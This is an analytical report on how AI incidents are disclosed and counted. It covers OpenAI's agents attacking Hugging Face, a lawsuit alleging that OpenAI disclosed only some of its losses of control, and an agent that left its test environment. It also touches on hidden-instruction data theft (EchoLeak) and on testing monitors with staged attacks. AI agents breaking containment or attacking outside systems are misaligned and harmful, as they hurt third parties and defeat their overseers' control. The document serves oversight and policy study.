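OpenAI confirmed its role in the Hugging Face attack eight days after the attack ended and published a detailed report after 44 days, on 26 August. The Australian government heard about the Medicare intrusion only after twelve weeks. In October, OpenAI admitted that it had responded poorly.

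A long delay can reflect different failings:

total delay = time until the provider finds out + time until it tells the victim

How long a provider takes to discover an incident mostly reflects how well it monitors its agents. A delay in disclosing the incident after that can raise doubts about its honesty, although a company may also need a few days to establish what happened. If people see the Australian delay as disorganisation, the experiments suggest that OpenAI's admission should help, but it could confirm the suspicions of those who see the delay as concealment.

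The delay also depends on when one starts counting. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed warning signs for weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report lists unexpected communication between agents in May and an outage that agents caused in early July. These facts count against OpenAI's monitoring, but the company published them even though they made it look worse.

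#### Whether outsiders examined it

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents from its own evidence, so readers did not have to rely only on OpenAI. Outside researchers also published reports on 26 August. OpenAI said it had worked with advisers including the security company CrowdStrike. An adviser can improve an investigation, but a victim with its own logs is better placed to contradict the provider.

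California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK, his complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 times it had lost control of its agents during tests, but had made only 27 of them public. These incidents were not necessarily successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations.

The gap would matter to anyone who took OpenAI's disclosures as a sign of openness. In the experiment with Drew, the chatbot corrected the only error it was meant to have made. A provider, however, can disclose some incidents promptly and leave others out, and users who have seen only the disclosures may give it too much credit.

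#### What changed

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it was isolating its test environments better, restricting their internet access, tightening control over its models' internal parameters and increasing monitoring. In its report, it also said it planned regular automated security tests and a more centralised incident response.

The complaint describes a further incident on 20 September, after OpenAI had started these improvements. An agent allegedly left its test environment during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the training continued for another two hours before people stopped it. If the account is correct, the means of stopping the agent failed despite the quick detection. If OpenAI had promised only faster detection, it could count this as partial progress. But anyone who took its statements as a promise to keep agents contained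 would see a broken promise, which particularly damaged trust in the robot studies.

The Australian minister asked for the Medicare portal's data to be moved. Moving it would protect the data from other intruders as well as from OpenAI's agents, but would not show that those agents have become safer.

#### Two accounts of the same attack

OpenAI and California disagree about what kind of failure the Hugging Face attack was. OpenAI presents it as a mistake from which it is learning. The company called the incident a "warning shot" and described the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to complete the tests. It also said that customer data and commercial services were unaffected, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*.

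*Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing* (Grande, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". In a statement reported in TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*, Bonta challenges OpenAI's integrity, alleging that it knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public.

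The public may judge companies as the students judged the job applicant. If so, OpenAI's openness will help it only if people accept its account, and the lawsuit could therefore affect trust even if the penalties are small. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, but it could count them differently. The state also wants an injunction and an order to remedy the alleged public nuisance, and these orders could constrain OpenAI more than the penalties.

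### Trust that the system has not earned

A skilful response could make people trust a system that is no safer than before. Participants in the experiments rated Drew's expertise about 0.8 points higher when he corrected himself, although every version of Drew made the same kind of error and the researchers had arranged the correction. Sen and Lee also cite a study in which people found agents that corrected their own mistakes more capable than agents that made none. A company could exploit this by publicising small errors it had quickly fixed.

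Much of the research measures repair against the level of trust before the failure, which is often the wrong target for security. In the earlier example of calibrated trust, staff trusted an assistant at 0.8 when its security merited only 0.6. If the provider apologised for the breach without fixing the weakness and staff trust returned to 0.8, the repair would be complete by that measure, but staff would be over-trusting the assistant again.

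A good explanation of a repair can help staff judge a system's safety more accurately, as well as persuade them to trust it. If the provider fixes a weakness but explains the fix badly, staff may keep avoiding a system that has become safer. Their trust should depend on whether the response contains evidence that would be hard to produce without fixing the weakness.

An apology is weak evidence that a provider has fixed the problem that led to a breach, since almost any provider can apologise. A test by outsiders can be much stronger evidence. Suppose that half of all breached providers have fixed the problem, and that a system passes the test 90% of the time if the problem is fixed and 20% of the time if not. A pass then raises the probability that the problem is fixed from 50% to about 82%. If every provider apologises, an apology leaves that probability at 50%.

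People may respond to this kind of evidence as well. Sen and Lee cite research in which robots that demonstrably improved ended up more trusted than at the start, while no purely verbal response fully restored trust after repeated failures. However, it is easier to show that a robot has stopped dropping boxes than that an assistant has stopped leaking data. A few months without another incident after a breach may seem to demonstrate improvement, but they are weak evidence that an attacker would fail.

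A detailed account of an incident can also be useful without restoring trust. Washenko (2026) introduced *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, her article on OpenAI's August report, by welcoming the company's transparency but adding that real trust in its people would be better. Banks that tightened controls on their own agents after the attack could use such a report to decide which permissions to remove, whether or not they trusted OpenAI again.

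## Whether incident reporting can make the record informative

In an invented example, a hospital is choosing between two suppliers of AI assistants. Over the past year, supplier A published 36 security incidents and supplier B published 15. Because A is used twice as much, the hospital divides by the number of sessions and gets 0.36 published incidents per million sessions for A and 0.30 for B. B still looks slightly safer, even though its true incident rate is five times A's.

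What a customer sees depends on more than how often something goes wrong:

visible incidents = true incidents × share detected × share disclosed

visible rate = visible incidents / exposure

Exposure is the amount of use that produced the incidents, such as sessions or agent hours. For the two suppliers, the figures are:

| | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 40 | 100 |
| Share detected | 90% | 30% |
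| Share of those disclosed | 100% | 50% |
| Visible incidents | 36 | 15 |
| Sessions | 100 million | 50 million |
| Visible rate per million | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| True rate per million | 0.40 | 2.00 |

Suppose a new law forces B to disclose every incident it knows about. Its visible incidents would double to 30, or 0.60 per million sessions, which is still less than a third of the true rate because B never noticed the other 70.

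Trends can mislead in the same way. If B improves its monitoring so that it detects 60% of incidents, and also cuts the true number from 100 to 80, its disclosed incidents rise from 15 to 24, a 60% increase, even though the company has become safer.

The counts are also small enough for chance to matter. If incidents happen independently, a count of *n* has a standard error of about √*n*, so A's rate is 0.36 ± 0.06 and B's is 0.30 ± 0.08. The difference could easily be due to chance. More years of data would reduce that error, but would not correct for the incidents that B misses or hides.

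### Checking a public count against better data

California requires every company that tests driverless cars on its roads to report each collision within ten days and its autonomous mileage every year. These reports offer a rare chance to check how inaccurate a public count of incidents can be. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the collision reports with the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that relies mostly on news coverage.

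Between January 2019 and February 2025, the database never recorded more than four incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports a month. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12, and allowing for delays in news coverage raised it to no more than 0.20. Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into a stage, such as "rapid expansion", once using each source. The two sources gave the same stage in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

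Some of this mismatch comes from scope. The database includes crashes outside California and crashes of human-supervised Teslas, while the state's reports include minor bumps that no journalist would cover. But a reader who used the database to judge whether driverless cars in California were getting safer would have learned almost nothing.

From late 2020 to late 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed flat while companies drove more miles, so incidents per million miles fell, though not by a statistically significant amount. Abraham and colleagues warn that unless incident counts are adjusted for how much AI is used, they will probably make people think AI is becoming more hazardous when it is only becoming more common.

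In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to make the correction for chatbots that encourage suicide or self-harm, or fail to discourage it, a problem with no mandatory reports. They combined OpenAI's published figures with estimates of how many Americans use chatbots.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
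| Estimated conversations in which users sought support about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated harmful responses among them | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |

Database entries rose sixfold, while the estimated harm rose by about two-thirds and the harm per conversation fell by almost half. The estimates are rough because they assume that every chatbot behaves like OpenAI's. After allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues estimated only a 59% probability that their conclusion was right and exposure had risen while the harm per conversation had fallen.

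Their method works less well for attacks. They could not classify the trend in cyberattacks or deepfake scams because attackers do not disclose their attacks and failed attempts usually go unreported. The number of sessions is also a crude measure of exposure to attacks, because most sessions involve no attacker.

### Where the databases get their cases

Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, compare nine collections of AI incidents and vulnerabilities, with entry counts updated to July 2026. Most take their cases from news stories or research papers. These are some of the main ones:

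| Collection | Entries | How cases arrive | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Over 1,500 | Anyone can submit a public report, and editors review it | Events that nobody wrote about |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Over 16,600 | It gathers news reports | The same events, and it contains many duplicates |
| MITRE's case studies | 31 | Research papers and the media | Nearly everything that nobody studied in detail |
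| Huntr | Over 2,300 | Registered users submit vulnerabilities | Whether anyone exploited them |
| Grosse and colleagues | 32 | Anonymous reports | Organisations that did not take part |

The number of reports in a collection is a poor measure of how much has gone wrong. In the self-harm study, Mengesha and colleagues searched the incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and found 77 matches for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles that discussed the problem in general, three individual cases remained.

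The AI Incident Database avoids some of this by grouping all reports of one event under a shared identifier. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), its founding paper, explains this system and describes the number of reports as a rough measure of public interest. The number in the title of *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a talk by the database's director, counts articles and other documents, about four for each incident.

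Apart from public spirit, contributors have little reason to report incidents. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared the database with AIAAIC, a similar repository, and found that both accept submissions from anyone, check them before publication and offer no incentive. Mengesha and colleagues add that news-based collections favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English. Both repositories would probably miss a slow leak from a billing assistant in Lisbon, for example.

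Even a complete list of AI incidents might not help a buyer compare suppliers. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of how AI companies handle reports of flaws, found that only 320 of 1,130 incidents from the AI Incident Database involved any of 47 AI vendors.

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, has an AI incident-sharing scheme in which organisations submit incidents in confidence. Trusted contributors receive anonymised information in return. The scheme can capture incidents that never made the news, but a patient or a small business cannot use it to look up a supplier.

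Vulnerability lists are older and better organised than AI incident databases. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, started in 1999, gives each known weakness in a product a public number. It now includes weaknesses in AI products, such as EchoLeak, which let an attacker use a hidden instruction to extract data from Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An operator can look up the number and check whether its version of the product is affected. But one weakness can lead to many incidents or none, so the number of weaknesses listed is a poor measure of harm.

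The largest incidents of 2026 do not fit neatly into any of these schemes. Bieringer and colleagues define an AI security incident as the compromise of an AI system that leads to harm. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the AI system was the intruder, so a database that applied this definition strictly could omit the attack that banks found most alarming.

### What researchers have learned from the cases

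Dorton and Stanley (2024), in *Evidence-Based List of Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering (ELATE)*, used the AI Incident Database to study trust. They searched for reports that mentioned trust, then looked for quotations or actions that showed a loss of it, such as an organisation suspending a system. They kept only the thirty incidents for which they could complete the sentence "[Human(s)] lost trust in [AI system]" with a specific person or group and a specific system.

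The study also drew on eight interviews with professionals who used AI, mostly in national security and aviation, and on 29 cases from earlier work. For each case, the researchers asked what had affected trust and whether developers could have prevented it. In one interview, users were angry that a new version of a tool hid the raw data, because they had relied on that data to notice what the AI missed. The study produced a list of 53 topics for developers to consider, each with questions such as how users might check an output.

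The 30 incidents are real examples of lost trust, which laboratory studies cannot provide. But Dorton and Stanley chose only incidents in which people had lost trust, so the sample cannot show how often incidents have that effect. The list is meant to help developers earn trust, and it does not measure whether the people who lost trust were right to do so.

Grosse and colleagues (2024) studied security more directly in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, using the 32 incidents in the table. Many of these happened because an organisation had not followed ordinary security or privacy practices. This is useful for operators to know, because they may be worrying about exotic attacks on a model while neglecting basic protections, such as changing an old password to the database behind it. The sample can't be used to estimate a rate because it is too small and depends too much on who volunteered.

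An earlier survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), asked practitioners whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems, how many times, and what the worst case was. Asking people can reveal incidents that no newspaper reported, although respondents can only describe the ones they noticed.

### What the law makes companies report

Compulsory reporting could raise the share of incidents that companies disclose, at least to a regulator. According to Mengesha and colleagues, by May 2026 only the European Union, California and New York had passed laws that require reports of AI incidents specifically. The main duties are these:

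| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | A national authority |
| EU AI Act, the most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident, which under the voluntary code of practice includes a serious cybersecurity breach | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 5 days for a serious breach | The EU's AI Office |
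| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A serious safety incident involving a frontier model | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

None of these laws requires the company to publish its report. In Europe, reports go to different bodies, and nobody has to combine or publish them. California's emergency office will issue an anonymised annual summary from 2027. The summary may show whether incidents are becoming more common, but it will not help a hospital choose between two suppliers.

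The reporting triggers also leave gaps. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) points out that the EU's reporting duty for high-risk systems depends on harm, so a company need not report a near miss or a compromise that has not yet caused harm. In California, theft of a model's internal parameters or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, in which nobody was hurt, would have to qualify on other grounds, for instance that the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

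Providers of high-risk AI systems in the EU have had to report serious incidents since 2 August 2026, but a 2026 amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed most other requirements for these systems. Those requirements now take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and public services, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They include automatic logging, so for more than a year a provider may have to report an incident without having been required to keep the logs that would explain it.

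When logging becomes compulsory, companies must keep the logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this may be too short if an attacker gradually plants false information in an agent's memory. A hospital that discovers the problem in the eighth month might no longer have the evidence of how it began.

Users may be more likely to hear about an incident because of older laws. Under the EU's data protection rules, for example, a company must tell people if a breach of their personal data puts them at high risk. This requirement covers a leak of patients' conversations, but not an agent that attacks a stranger's server and takes no personal data.

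### Confidential reports in aviation

Aviation inspired the AI Incident Database, whose *Defining an “AI Incident”* explains the comparison. In aviation, a small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but one that burns a crew member is an accident. Airlines and regulators study both because the same faulty wire could cause either.

Pilots and engineers know about many events that nobody else would notice, so aviation's reporting system depends on their willingness to use it. An EU regulation from 2014 combines compulsory and voluntary reporting with a "just culture", in which people are not punished for honest mistakes, and it requires authorities to remove identifying details. In the United States, pilots send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot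 reports it within ten days.

Confidentiality should produce more reports, because companies risk less by submitting them. If AI companies noticed 1,000 near misses in a year, they might report 100 under their own names, but 700 if a regulator kept the names secret. These numbers are invented, but engineers would have far more to learn from with confidential reporting, although customers couldn't use the reports to tell a careful supplier from a careless one.

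A sensible scheme could let companies report near misses in confidence but make public any incident that harmed somebody, along with the company's name. Similarly, aviation investigators publish detailed reports on serious accidents. Passengers rarely read these reports, but they benefit because regulators can ground an aircraft in response.

For most uses, AI does not yet have an equivalent of aviation's confidential incident reporting. Attackers, unlike the weather, can read incident reports and change their behaviour in response. Pilots also usually know when they have had a near miss, but an operator may not know that an assistant followed a hidden instruction, and a promise of confidentiality cannot prompt someone to report an incident they are unaware of.

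### What a report needs to contain

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and colleagues, proposes three ways to improve the reporting of flaws in general-purpose AI, including flaws that haven't harmed anyone. It recommends a standard form for reporting a flaw, legal protection for outside researchers who follow agreed rules, and a way to send each report to every company that might share the problem, since attacks that work on one model often work on others.

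*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests that investigators look for an incident's causes in three places: the system itself, such as its training; the context, such as a hidden instruction in a web page; and the agent's reasoning, such as a misunderstanding of what the user wanted. Operators can use the distinction to decide what to do next. If a web page caused the problem, blocking unknown pages might help, but if the agent misunderstood a normal request, the same failure could happen with trusted documents.

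Pustozerova and colleagues, who drew on 23 experts, add details that are useful when an attacker is involved. They want reports to separate what an agent could do from what it did. An assistant might have permission to delete files but never delete any. A company might require a person to approve every change, while the employee responsible clicks "approve" without reading. They also want reports to record who delegated the task, whose identity the agent used, and what it read from and wrote to its memory.

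For a user or an operator, a helpful public report would cover:

- the product, the model version and what the customer was using it for
- the tools and permissions the agent had, and which of them it used
- how much it was allowed to do alone, and how much it did alone
- where the problem entered, such as an email, a stored memory or a stolen password
- who suffered harm, and which data the intruder reached
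- who discovered the incident, when, and when the victims heard about it
- what the provider changed, and who tested the change
- the amount of use over the period, and any change in how the provider looks for incidents.

Pustozerova and colleagues' table describes the agent but does not include the last item. Without it, a reader cannot calculate an incident rate or tell whether a rise in incidents came from better monitoring.

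Suppliers also need common definitions, or one will count every blocked email and another only confirmed thefts. Bieringer and colleagues developed their reporting scheme after discussions with twelve experts, and a European standards body has since chosen it as the basis for a standard. In their tests, different people classified the same incidents similarly, but ChatGPT was of limited use for the task. A regulator that expected thousands of reports would therefore need staff to read them.

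### Estimating what nobody reported

Testers can stage harmless attacks to help estimate how many incidents a supplier misses, which better reporting forms do not reveal. If they hide 20 instructions in documents and the supplier's monitoring catches six, the monitoring detects about 30% of attacks of that kind. A customer could then roughly estimate the true incident rate by dividing the supplier's reported incident rate by 0.3 and by the share of detected incidents it discloses. The estimate holds only for attackers who behave like the testers.

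Another method comes from counting wild animals. Suppose the supplier finds *n*₁ incidents, outside researchers independently find *n*₂, and *m* appear on both lists. If the two searches are independent, the total is about

*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Supplier B found 30 of its 100 incidents. If outsiders found 20, including six already on B's list, the formula would correctly estimate the total at 30 × 20 / 6 = 100. In practice, both groups will tend to notice the most conspicuous incidents, which increases the overlap. If the overlap were 12, the estimate would fall to 50, half the true total.

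The disclosed share is harder to estimate because outsiders need access to the supplier's private list. Legal investigations occasionally provide that access. If California's allegations against OpenAI are correct, the company had disclosed at most about a third of its losses of control during tests. An auditor could check the disclosed share every year without a lawsuit by comparing a sample of the supplier's internal alerts with what it published.

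### Attackers, honest suppliers and public alarm

Attackers could learn a method from a detailed incident report. With ordinary software, people who find a weakness usually tell the supplier first, wait for a fix and then publish. This works less well if the weakness can't be fully fixed, as with hidden instructions that a language model may follow. The supplier might then have to publish which permissions operators should remove and withhold the wording of the attack.

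Attackers can also exploit the reporting system. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an attacker who learns which events trigger a report and designs an attack that avoids them. Another attacker might target a competitor to make it disclose confidential information. Publishing only totals does not fully prevent such disclosure. If a regulator announces 12 incidents among suppliers of hospital assistants, someone who filed 11 false reports knows that the remaining one is real and may be able to guess whose it is. Broad categories and limited access to the details reduce these risks, but they also make the published information less useful.

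Secrecy hurts defenders too. Research cited by Pustozerova and colleagues suggests that attackers prefer cheap, reliable methods such as phishing and stolen passwords. Attackers learn little from a report that a company left an agent's password in a shared folder, but the report might prompt other companies to check their own.

A more serious problem is that organisations can be worse off for reporting honestly. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) observes that an organisation that shares an incident suffers the harm, such as bad publicity, while everyone else gets much of the benefit. McGregor adds that safety data can become evidence in a product liability case. In the example, if every visible incident costs a supplier $1 million in sales, A loses $36 million and B loses $15 million. A could save money by disclosing less, or by removing the monitoring that finds the incidents.

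Penalties for concealing incidents encourage suppliers to disclose them. Suppose a supplier expects a published incident to cost $1 million and thinks there is a 10% chance that outsiders would discover a hidden one. Hiding the incident is cheaper on average unless discovery would cost more than $10 million. But the penalty applies only to incidents the supplier knows about, so on its own it gives the supplier a reason not to look. A regulator would also have to require adequate monitoring and test it. Customers could help by holding an incident against the supplier less if the supplier found and reported it than if a victim had to uncover it.

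Reporting might also alarm the public without informing it. Abraham and colleagues describe a blog post in which the AI Incident Database said that deepfake fraud had become "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale. The claim may well be true, but the newspaper had presented an informal post as research.

Incident reports would be more informative if they stated how much a system was used alongside the number of incidents. Withholding incidents would help less, because people would then learn about them from leaks and lawsuits. Reports should still include the total, since the chatbots in the self-harm study became safer per conversation while the total number of harmful responses grew. A health ministry needs that total to plan for the people harmed, even though a patient deciding whether to use a service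 mainly needs the rate.

### Whether reporting improves calibrated trust

CSET's *AI Incident Collection*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, lists building trust among the possible benefits of incident reporting but says that collecting data does not automatically produce those benefits. This is more careful than many arguments for incident reporting, which assume that reporting will make trust more accurate. Building trust is also different from making it accurate, since more trust in supplier B would be a mistake.

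Most of the existing evidence doesn't address whether incident reporting can make the record informative. Mengesha and colleagues surveyed 44 people, mostly professionals in AI risk and safety, and 95% said they would use incident trends that someone else had worked out if the method was sound, which shows demand among specialists. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) reports that other researchers have tried using the AI Incident Database in classrooms to make students more aware of AI's harms. Greater awareness of harm in general doesn't necessarily enable a student to tell which of two assistants is safer.

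Abraham and colleagues come closest to testing whether people can draw sound conclusions from an imperfect record. After their statistical models failed to match California's collision data, they read the reports in the AI Incident Database and drew on their knowledge of the industry. They identified Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its withdrawal after a crash in 2023 as the main changes in risk, and two of these dates roughly fit the collision data. This suggests that experts can learn more from reading incident reports than from simply counting them. But they had seen the collision data before making these judgements, and they were experts judging an industry rather than users deciding how far to trust a product.

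None of these studies measures whether reports bring people's trust closer to what a system deserves. A simple experiment could test this using the two suppliers from the start of this section. One group of hospital buyers would see only the number of published incidents, a second would also see the number of sessions, and a third would see both figures plus an auditor's estimates of how much each supplier detects and discloses. Supplier A is the right choice, so researchers could count how many buyers in each group chose it and how much patient data they were willing to give each supplier. They would also need a version in which the supplier with more published incidents is actually worse, to check that buyers had used the figures rather than simply favouring the supplier that published more incidents.
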